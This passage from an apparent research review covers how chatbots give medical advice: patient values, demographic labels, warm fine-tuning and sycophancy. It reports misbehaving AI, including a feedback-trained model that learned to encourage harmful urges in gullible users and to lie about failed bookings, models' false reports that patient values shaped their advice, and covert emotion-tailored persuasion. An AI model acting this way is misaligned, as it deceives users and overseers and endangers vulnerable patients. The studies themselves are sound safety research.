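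The scale also limits how far a model's recommendation can move. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so they could move down only one point for a patient who wanted gentler treatment but up three for one who wanted everything done. Basu observes that both responded more to a patient's wish for a long life than to a wish for good quality of life. Their low starting point probably explains part of this, since GPT-5.2 started higher and showed the reverse pattern. A cautious default may already suit a patient who wants gentle care, but a model that doesn't change its recommendation scores zero for sensitivity and counts as failing to move in the right direction.

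Claude's and Gemini's ratings never moved against what the patient wanted overall. Their sensitivity was zero for every statement on which they missed Basu's prediction. GPT-5.2 missed two predictions but had zero sensitivity for only one statement, so at least one of its ratings must have moved against the patient's stated wish.

The perfect acknowledgment rate is less impressive than it sounds, because each model was filling in a true-or-false field about its own reply after the prompt had told it to use the patient's preferences. In a separate field, Gemini reported every time that those preferences had influenced its recommendation, including when the patient put quality of life first and Gemini's rating stayed the same in both cases. The wording of the advice may have changed in ways that a five-point scale can't capture. But a patient who reads that a recommendation reflects her values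 can't tell from that statement whether it would have been the same without them.

The scale would also miss much of what matters to religious patients. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood may want every other available treatment, so a model could fully respect her refusal without changing its rating.

### Defaults and attempts to correct them

The choice of model made more difference than most of the patients' statements. With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its advice for the patient with chest discomfort at 4, while Claude and Gemini rated theirs at 2. That gap is wider than the average shift any model made in response to a patient. Since the models rated their own advice, some of the gap could come from differences in what each model rates as aggressive.

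The RAISE Symposium, an expert group, has proposed labels for medical AI, like nutrition labels on food, that would disclose such defaults. Basu offers his measurements as a prototype. He notes that one figure per model would not be enough, because GPT-5.2 rated its advice at 4 for the heart patient but 3 for the cancer patient.

He also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the heart case. In the two most successful, he asked the model either to score each treatment against several criteria or to state its own default leanings before recommending anything. Each raised directional concordance from four of the eight statements to five. Asking the model to list the patient's values first slightly reduced its sensitivity. None of the changes was statistically significant.

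One of the six attempts accidentally shows how noisy the ratings are. Basu had a second prompt criticise GPT-5.2's recommendation from an ethical standpoint but did not use the criticism to revise it. The recommendation therefore came from the same prompt as before, at a setting meant to make replies repeatable, but two of the 13 ratings still changed. Listing the patient's values also changed two ratings. With only one run per version, a difference of one statement out of eight could easily be chance.

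Basu calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one with 20 to 30 cases, repeated runs and clinicians to judge the advice. The pilot gives good reason to distrust a model's own report that it used a patient's values, but it can't establish which model uses them best.

### Models that discuss both sides and choose the same one

A larger study gives firmer evidence that models' recommendations reflect both what patients value and the models' own priorities. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas with help from a model, and two physicians reviewed each one. Every dilemma offered two medically reasonable options and stated what the patient, or the person deciding for her, wanted. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times in the role of an experienced physician, and 25 US physicians answered each dilemma once.

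The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas neither option won more than 70% of their votes. The typical model, however, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and it was no less consistent on the ones that divided the physicians.

To test whether the models were responding to the patient's values, Chandak and colleagues rewrote the sentences that expressed them and tested three models again. Paraphrasing these sentences changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original question. Reversing the values changed 23%. The models evidently responded to the meaning of these sentences, not just their wording, but more than three-quarters of their decisions stayed the same after the reversal. Some of those decisions may have been reasonable, because a patient's wishes are only one consideration in a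 dilemma about, say, who should receive an organ.

The study also estimated how much weight each model gave to four principles of medical ethics. These are autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing what is best for her), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing her good fairly against other people's). Each option carries a mark for each principle: +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Detaining a psychiatric patient against her will, for example, promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. If Δ is the difference between the two options' marks, the method looks for the weights *w* that best predict a model's choices:

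Log-odds of choosing option 1 = *w*(autonomy) × Δ(autonomy) + the same product for each of the other three principles

When the weights are converted to shares that add up to 100%, autonomy's share was about 44% for the physicians as a group, but only 6% to 13% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models' shares were within the range for individual physicians.

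These shares are less precise than they look. The conversion magnifies differences, so a gap of 0.5 between two weights becomes a ratio of nearly seven to one between their shares. When other physicians re-marked the options, only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of the four principles. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians, so that finding is more credible than any exact percentage.

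A patient would find it hard to notice such priorities in a reply. On average, the models' explanations mentioned 86% of the principles at stake and gave the two sides equal weight before recommending one option. A reader may reasonably think the decision was close, even though the model would have given nearly everyone with the same case the same answer. Human doctors have priorities too, but a patient who asks a second doctor has a fair chance of getting a different opinion, while a patient who asks the same chatbot again rarely will.

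In an earlier Mayo Clinic study of autonomy, *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5, all since superseded, on 44 yes-or-no cases. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack refuses help from the ambulance crew his wife called. He is distressed but knows who and where he is, and the models had to decide whether the crew should take him to hospital anyway. GPT-4o matched the majority view of five physicians in 27 of the 44 cases, Llama 3.1 in 26, and Gemini 1.5 in 22, which is no better than chance.

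After the researchers revised the prompts, agreement rose to between 38 and 40 of the 44 cases. But they kept revising the prompts on those same cases until agreement stopped improving, so it is unknown whether the gains would carry over to new ones. Some of the new wording also gave away the answer. In one case, the question was whether a surgeon could operate on a nine-year-old whose teacher had brought her to hospital. Gemini's answer changed from yes to no when the researchers instead asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". A patient at home would need to know already that consent was the problem to ask the question that way.

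### When the way a patient writes changes the advice

Medical advice should depend on a patient's values, not on her punctuation. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways meant to preserve the medical content. The messages came from invented cancer cases and from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version, and a smaller model recorded whether the reply told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource.

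The table gives results for the advice about managing at home. Models' answers vary from run to run, so each figure shows how many percentage points more often the advice changed than when the researchers repeated the original question.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
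| Hesitant, uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Added exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| All in lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |

Dramatic language had the largest effect, and it pushed some patients towards too little care. The rewriting could have altered the medical facts, since a small model, Llama-3-8B, produced the dramatic and hesitant versions, and the dramatic ones were 10% to 15% longer than the originals. The researchers checked these rewrites by hand. The versions with added exclamation marks avoided this risk because a simple program inserted the marks without changing any words.

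After most of the changes, the models were more likely to wrongly stop advising women than men to see a clinician. Gourabathina and colleagues warn against expecting any particular change to have the same effect every time. Their main finding, that the advice is unstable, is consistent with the gap Singh and colleagues found between clinicians' and patients' accounts of the same illness.

A developer may intend a chatbot to answer a frightened patient more gently without changing its medical advice. These results suggest that, at least in older models, the emotion in a patient's message can change the advice too.

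*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same mental health cases, worded as a clinician, a relative or the patient might describe them. Many models answered clinicians as a colleague would and gave relatives and patients simpler, more hedged advice. Simpler wording may well help a patient, but the models' recommendations also differed depending on the speaker.

### When a label changes the advice

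Omar, Soffer and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system and medical school in New York, tested how labels for a patient's identity affect models' medical decisions (*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, 2024). They wrote 500 emergency cases and presented each one without a label and with each of 23 labels. Nine models answered four questions about each version, on urgency, tests, admission and mental health assessment, which produced 432,000 answers. The version published in 2025 had 1,000 cases, 32 variations and more than 1.7 million answers, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

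In the 2024 version, Omar and colleagues list gender identity, race and ethnicity, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation as categories, but not religion. The labels included "Arab" and "Middle Eastern", which a model might associate with Islam, but the experiment can't separate religion from ethnicity. The main differences reported from the larger version also concern race, housing, sexuality, gender and income rather than religion.

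Mental health advice changed most. In one case, a 45-year-old had lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. With no label, most of the models did not recommend a mental health assessment, and two physicians who reviewed the case agreed that none was needed. At least five of the nine models changed their answer when the patient was labelled gay, bisexual, transgender or non-binary, and also when the label was "heterosexual". Prejudice against a minority can't explain the change for heterosexual patients. The models may have treated any mention of sexuality as relevant, much as models did with religious labels in the financial advice study.

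Omar and colleagues then questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which a label had led it to recommend an assessment. In 30, it cited the patient's identity, for example by saying that the group was more vulnerable to mental illness, and it withdrew 20 of those recommendations. In the other ten, it cited reasons such as symptoms or stress, and it withdrew only four. These figures are only a rough guide to what caused the original answers, because a model's account of its own reasons may be inaccurate and models often back down when challenged.

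In the ten unexplained changes, GPT-4o altered its advice because of who the patient was, but its replies did not mention this. The opposite happened in Basu's experiment, where Gemini's replies cited the patient's values as an influence even though its rating had not moved. The woman deciding about chemotherapy could meet either problem. A chatbot might write warmly about her duty to look after her body and then give the recommendation it gives everyone, or it might leave out a treatment that it associates with religious refusal without ever mentioning her faith. She would probably find the first reply more personal, although her religion had changed only the second.

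A developer or a hospital could find both problems by repeating the question with one detail changed, but reading one reply more carefully would not reveal either.

More recent models still respond to labels, although how much depends on the model and the question. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) tested three models on dental X-rays with and without details of the patient's background. The details changed how invasive the recommended treatment was in 8.2% of comparisons for GPT-5.4, 3.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, Claude's diagnosis changed more often than the other models' did, in 14.1% of comparisons.

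One study of bias in medicine did include religion. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for associations with Buddhism, Islam and Judaism, as well as race, gender, income and other categories. They made each model sort favourable and unfavourable words between two groups, or invent two people and decide which better fitted a description. All ten models showed some bias in every category, and the bias was strongest for race. However, the tests forced the models to choose between groups, which a chatbot answering one patient does not have to do. The study makes it plausible that a religious label could affect medical advice, as *Calibrated?* found with exam questions, but it does not show how often a label changes a treatment.

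### Parents who had already agreed

A religious cue misled models in another Mount Sinai study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025. Mount Sinai says that psychologist Daniel Kahneman's contrast between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking inspired the study. The researchers changed a detail in well-known puzzles and dilemmas to see whether models would detect the change.

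In a familiar dilemma, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs to survive. The usual answer is that doctors should seek authority to give it anyway, because parents may not let a child die for the parents' beliefs. Researchers changed the story so that the parents had consented, but models still recommended overriding the parents' supposed refusal.

The child would receive blood either way, so a test of the treatment alone would have missed the error. The harm would be to the family, because a hospital that followed the advice might go to court against parents who had agreed to the transfusion, giving them good reason to distrust it afterwards. The advice would also have seemed attentive to their religion, since it discussed the conflict between their faith and their child's life, but it replaced what they had said with an assumption about what religious parents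 want.

One altered dilemma cannot show how common this mistake is, and newer models may make it less often. But the mistake differs from the weak response to preferences that Basu measured, and prompting a model to give more weight to the patient's religion could make it worse. An adult Jehovah's Witness who has decided to accept a transfusion, or a particular blood product, needs a chatbot to give her decision more weight than her church's teaching, as does a Catholic patient who wants contraception.

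## Models trained to sound warm, and users who say they are sad

Reply A to the woman considering chemotherapy was gentle and still contained every figure. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer, to test whether a friendly persona changes only a chatbot's tone, as developers often assume. The warm models made more mistakes than the originals, including on medical questions, and the gap was widest when the user's message expressed sadness.

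### Five models and 3,667 friendlier replies

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its words lead users to infer good intentions. They picked 1,617 conversations from a public collection of about 100,000 donated by ChatGPT users. The sample was balanced between factual questions, requests for advice, creative tasks, technical tasks, refusals and other exchanges. They then had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style.

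*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the rewriting instructions. The researchers told GPT-4o to sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", say "we", and validate the user's feelings, but leave every fact unchanged. As a check, they compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

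They fine-tuned Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o, all 2024 models, on the warm replies. The fine-tuned models sounded warmer to human raters and scored higher on an automatic measure of warmth, which estimates how much more likely a text is to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said".

The original and warm models then answered 500 general knowledge questions, 500 that invite common misconceptions, 500 from medical exams and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers reworded the exam cases as a relative might put them, so that "A 15-year-old boy presents with" became "My brother, a 15-year-old". The models replied in free text. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people marked a sample to check its marking.

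Some versions of each question included a remark about the user's feelings, their relationship with the model, or what was at stake. The researchers also tested every version with and without a false belief stated by the user, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

### More errors, above all after a sad remark

On the plain questions, warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the average relative increase was 60%.

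| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| A remark about the stakes | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Each row compares warm and original models answering the same messages. The figures come from several analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. The result is clearly larger for sadness than for plain questions, while anger and happiness made no significant difference.

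Some of the publicity overstated the findings. The paper's abstract gives increases in error rates of 10 to 30 points, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) described the warm chatbots in a press release as up to 30% less accurate. Those figures must refer to particular models or conditions, since the average increase on plain questions was below 9 points in all four tests.

The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work, gives a medical example on its web page about the study. When asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack. That could encourage someone with chest pain to cough instead of calling an ambulance.

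The sad remarks were unrelated to the questions. In the paper's main example, a user feels "down about everything lately" and asks whether the Earth is flat. A patient's distress is usually about the subject of her question, which could make the effect stronger or weaker. The researchers also wrote only a few remarks, none of which expressed fear or faith. We can't assume that fear would widen the gap, since anger didn't.

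### What the controls rule out

To test whether warmth training had made the models less capable in general, Ibrahim and colleagues gave them standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematical reasoning. Four of the five did about as well as before on both. Llama-8b, the smallest, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, so a general loss of capability may explain some of its errors.

The warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, which suggests that the training did not weaken their safeguards, though this may not hold for every model. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four small models on the same kind of warm rewrites and found weaker refusals in some of them. They avoided this by training on warm replies that calmed a difficult user.

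The warm models' shorter answers were another possible cause. They averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only slightly, from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The most informative control was "cold" fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. It is therefore unlikely that the warm models made more errors simply because they were fine-tuned on these conversations. The result also makes it less likely that the errors came from facts GPT-4o lost or garbled while making the replies warmer. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the cold replies were made by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so they would have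 kept the same mistakes.

The researchers also gave three original models a system prompt asking for warmth, without further training. Accuracy fell, though by less and less consistently than after fine-tuning. The largest drops came when the user had stated a false belief, up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. A clinic could therefore cause the problem without fine-tuning, merely by asking its chatbot to be caring.

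### Is warmth to blame, or the training?

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the earlier study was wrong to blame warmth. They pointed out that it had no comparison model trained on the same conversations in their original tone. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows the percentage of medical exam questions each model answered correctly.

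| Model | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 58% | 59% |

Training lowered the scores regardless of tone, and a one-point difference on 500 questions could easily be due to chance. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the long, rambling training chats and the short factual tests. When they trained the models on warm answers to questions resembling the tests, the medical exam scores hardly changed.

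Shi and colleagues' main text does not discuss the cold fine-tuning, which is the best evidence against their explanation. If the conversations themselves did the damage, the cold models should have got worse too. Both results could still be right, because Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on their three largest models, while Shi and colleagues trained only small ones, on about ten times as many conversations. Small models may get worse after any heavy fine-tuning, as Llama-8b's drop in general knowledge suggests. Training a large model on the original replies would help to settle the question, but neither team did so.

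The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues gave the medical exam in multiple-choice form, which leaves little room for the vague reassurance a warm model can write in free text. In their sycophancy test, the models resisted the user's opinion in only 4% to 6% of cases before any training, so the test could hardly have detected a decline in resistance.

Some of their results support the original warning. A system prompt asking Llama-3.1-8B to be warm cut its score on free-text medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. Training for warmth on the test-like questions also lowered all three models' honesty scores, by 9 to 23 points. The honesty test checks, among other things, whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked neutrally.

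Shi and colleagues also put sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after factual questions. Free-text medical reasoning got worse in five of the six models they compared. The original Llama-3.1-8B fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the medical question. A frightened patient could therefore get a worse answer from a model that is too cautious as well as from one that is too agreeable. But the same remarks also made the models more honest.

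As a remedy, Shi and colleagues tried matching the tone to the task, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. This protected honesty better than constant warmth did on all three models, though it lowered some other scores. They chose the tone by the dataset each question came from, but a patient's question seldom fits only one category, as with the woman asking about chemotherapy, who wants medical facts and is also frightened.

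Together, the two studies make a good case that developers can't assume a model's answers will stay the same when they change its tone. They do not show how large the effect is in current commercial chatbots, whose makers use more elaborate training than either team did.

### The ChatGPT update that praised too much

A year before the warmth study appeared in *Nature*, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT for being too agreeable. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users soon posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising almost anything they told it.

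CNN (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT they had come off their medication and been through a "spiritual awakening journey". The chatbot replied that it was "so proud" of them and honoured their journey. The evidence is the user's own account. Gerken reports in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (BBC) that the account appeared on Reddit and that OpenAI declined to comment on it.

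Neither report names the medication or says whether a doctor had agreed to the change. A careful reply would have asked about both, since stopping some drugs abruptly is dangerous. The user described a medical decision in spiritual terms. In the part of the reply that the reports quote, ChatGPT accepted that description and added nothing medical. Reply B also took a patient's belief seriously, but it gave her the figures and asked what the belief meant for her choice.

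OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its fuller account, says that besides flattering users, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

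The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens generally. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the causes.

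The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) describes a hacker's claim to have extracted the update's prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's "vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". If the prompt is genuine, following it would have meant echoing the mood of users who were angry or in despair.

OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial liked it. Users' approval had also helped to make the model too agreeable.

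After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to let volunteers try some new versions early. By 2026 it was also using its physicians' rubrics to score health answers.

These changes concern one company, but the tendency is widespread. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Users preferred the more validating replies. The same review cites a 2026 study in which ten models faced repeated objections to their medical answers, and their resistance varied with the clinical task.

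### Why rewarding approval produces agreement

Developers who train a language model on people's preferences usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model, a second program that learns to predict which of two replies people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this training makes a model more likely to agree with a false belief.

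A common form of reward model assumes that the gap between two replies' rewards determines how often people choose one over the other:

Reward of reply 1 − reward of reply 2 = ln(share preferring reply 1 / share preferring reply 2)

In an idealised version of the training, each reply's new probability depends on its old probability, its reward, and a number β that stands for how hard the developer pushes for reward:

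New probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Suppose a patient writes that she feels fine and will stop taking her blood pressure tablets. Before this training, the model agrees with her in 20% of its replies and corrects her in the rest. If people prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, its reward is higher than the correction's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 when β is 1, and by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, when β is 5. The table uses these invented figures and assumes that all agreeing replies earn one reward and all corrections another.

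| People who prefer the agreeing reply | Agreement before training | After gentle training (β = 1) | After strong training (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 14% | 3% |
| 60% | 20% | 27% | 65% |
| 70% | 20% | 37% | 95% |

A modest preference among the raters can become a strong tendency in the model. The top row shows that the same process reduces agreement when people prefer to see the mistake corrected.

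Shapira and colleagues tested which happens in practice by pairing factual questions with a user's wrong answer and having existing reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreeing replies earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Preference training therefore reinforces a substantial minority of users' false beliefs while correcting many others.

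Distress could plausibly make the bias worse. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour a reply that feels supportive or in tune with the user's emotions, even if they don't share the user's belief. If that sympathy moved raters from the 60% row of the table to the 70% row, strong training would make the model agree almost every time. This is an inference, because the test questions expressed no distress.

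The warmth study's results for sadness fit this explanation but do not confirm it, because the warm fine-tuning used no ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues think the models may have learned to link warmth with agreement earlier, either from preference training or from human writing, in which people often soften hard truths to spare someone's feelings. Fine-tuning on warm replies would then strengthen that link.

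Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is greatest when the person who wrote the message rates the reply. A patient who wrongly believes that she can stop her tablets may give a correct answer a thumbs-down, whereas an independent rater might recognise that it is correct. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the people in the conversation, so if the conjecture is right, using these ratings as a reward is particularly risky for health advice.

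They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief, set just high enough to stop agreement from rising above its original level. They have not tried this in training, and it needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and falsehood. A program might recognise a false claim about a drug, but it has no comparable way to judge whether a patient is right that God wants her to refuse treatment, so the penalty would offer little protection against a model that endorsed her reasoning.

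### Learning which users to flatter

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of repeatedly training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as wanting to take drugs again, and rewarded it for supporting them. At first the model's advice was almost entirely appropriate, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage the urge.

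The researchers then made the simulation more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Only 2% still rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful urges, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on it. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while still advising everyone else properly. Other differences in the background text also worked, even without an explicit description of gullibility.

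Nobody designed this personalisation or instructed the model to find vulnerable people. It arose because treating them differently earned the most reward. When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

Remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely changed the therapy chatbot's behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a travel-booking setting, for example, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of the trip.

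Language models played the users in these experiments, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems, so the results do not show how often real users' ratings would have this effect. The effect could also go unnoticed. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies. To find such behaviour in a health chatbot, testers would have to write to it as a lonely, dependent or distressed patient might.

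## Friendly and emotional chatbots: effects on the people who use them

A chatbot's mistakes do more harm if its manner makes people less likely to question them. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 American adults use a health assistant called Aida that gave them false information. Some used a chatty version and others a plain one. Both versions made the same false claims, but people trusted the chatty one more.

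### False health claims from Aida

The participants, aged 18 to 77, all saw the same dialogue, which the researchers had scripted, but thought they were trying out a new assistant built on ChatGPT. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a report in a Russian online newspaper, describes how the two versions of the assistant differed. Unlike the plain Aida, the chatty Aida greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the conversation and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing.

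Liao and Sundar also varied whether participants could check the false claims. Some had no way to check, some saw a checking button that did not work, some had to check before continuing, and the rest could check or skip it.

The chatty style seems to have raised trust by weakening the prejudice that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgments and cannot detect emotions. People who met the chatty Aida held this prejudice less strongly, and those who held it less strongly trusted Aida more. They did not think the chatty version was more accurate or objective. An earlier conference abstract by Liao and Sundar instead attributed the result to the chatty Aida feeling more like a social presence. Like Chu and colleagues' account of shared values, both explanations rest on correlations between people's answers to different questions, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence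 that chattiness raised trust.

McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that this happened even when the information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". People who checked the claims found them much less credible and trusted Aida less as a result, whereas the button that did not work made almost no difference. But only 61 of the 122 people who were free to choose chose to check. The researchers tested checking only on false claims, so every check exposed an error. A real checking tool would sometimes confirm good advice and sometimes make mistakes.

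*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) also found that a warm chatbot made people more likely to agree with its wrong answers. Whether an answer was checked depended mainly on the person, since some users always checked and others never did. An optional button for checking answers may therefore do little for the users who most need it.

Aida was sociable, but it did not comfort participants or appeal to their fears or faith. The researchers switched all its conversational features on or off together, so the result could come from the small talk, the typing effect or the recalled details, which are the closest of the three to personalisation. Participants rated Aida and its claims but did not make a health decision. Even so, the result makes Ibrahim and colleagues' findings more worrying, because making a chatbot friendlier could both increase its errors and make users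 less inclined to look for them.

### A chatbot that received heart rate and pupil size

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot receives users' bodily signals, which are harder to control than what they say, without their knowledge. The 24 participants, recruited through a university, wore a virtual reality headset with a heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured their pupils. Each held four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, which argued against an opinion they had chosen. The topics were AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media. The researchers excluded personal health decisions.

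In two of the four conversations, the software gave the model the person's resting averages for heart rate and pupil size, and how much each had varied during the latest turn. The model also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone to suit it, and never mention the signals. In the other two conversations, it had neither the signals nor these instructions. Participants knew none of this until halfway through, when the experimenter told them that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupils.

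| | With signals | Without signals |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness rating before participants knew (1–7) | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Conversations after which opinion moved towards the chatbot's | 25 of 47 | 12 of 46 |
| Opinion did not move | 16 of 47 | 28 of 46 |
| Opinion moved away | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |
| Replies containing a question mark | 68% | 92% |

The first row shows how persuasive people thought the chatbot was, and the next three show whether their own opinion changed. People who found the chatbot persuasive did not always change their opinion. One participant said the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but that they had not changed his or her already very strong opinion. On average, opinions shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot on a seven-point scale when it had the signals, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect on opinion could be close to zero.

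While the sensors were secret, their signals raised the persuasiveness rating by 1.42 points. After participants were told about the sensors, the signals raised it by only 0.33 points, which could be chance, but Wei and colleagues found no matching drop in how far opinions moved. Telling people about the sensors may have made them more critical of the chatbot without making them harder to influence. But the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings.

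Knowing about the sensors did not help people see how the chatbot used them. One participant said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Most visibly, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions. Its conversations were also slightly shorter. A user could not tell from these changes that the chatbot was responding to her pulse.

The experiment does not show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the signals and the instructions, in 15% when it had only the instructions, and in 3% when it had only the signals. Neither stage tested the model with fake signals and the same instructions, so a model that reacted confidently to random numbers might have been just as persuasive.

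Some movement towards the chatbot would have occurred anyway, because people chose topics on which they held clear views, and anyone who began at the end of the scale could only stay there or move towards the other side. This applies equally with and without the signals, so comparing the two columns is more informative than looking at either figure alone.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses, and this chatbot nearly fits that definition. Its instructions required secrecy, and it tried to use a state the person had not chosen to reveal. Watches and earbuds can supply similar signals, so a health product could do the same without a headset. A racing heart during a conversation about chemotherapy might come from fear or from having just climbed the stairs. Wei and colleagues recommend that such products continuously show when they are using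 body signals, let people turn this off without losing the service, and record which signals reached the model.

### Emotional pressure when users say goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot character, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. After four exchanges, the model sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then judged whether the app's reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

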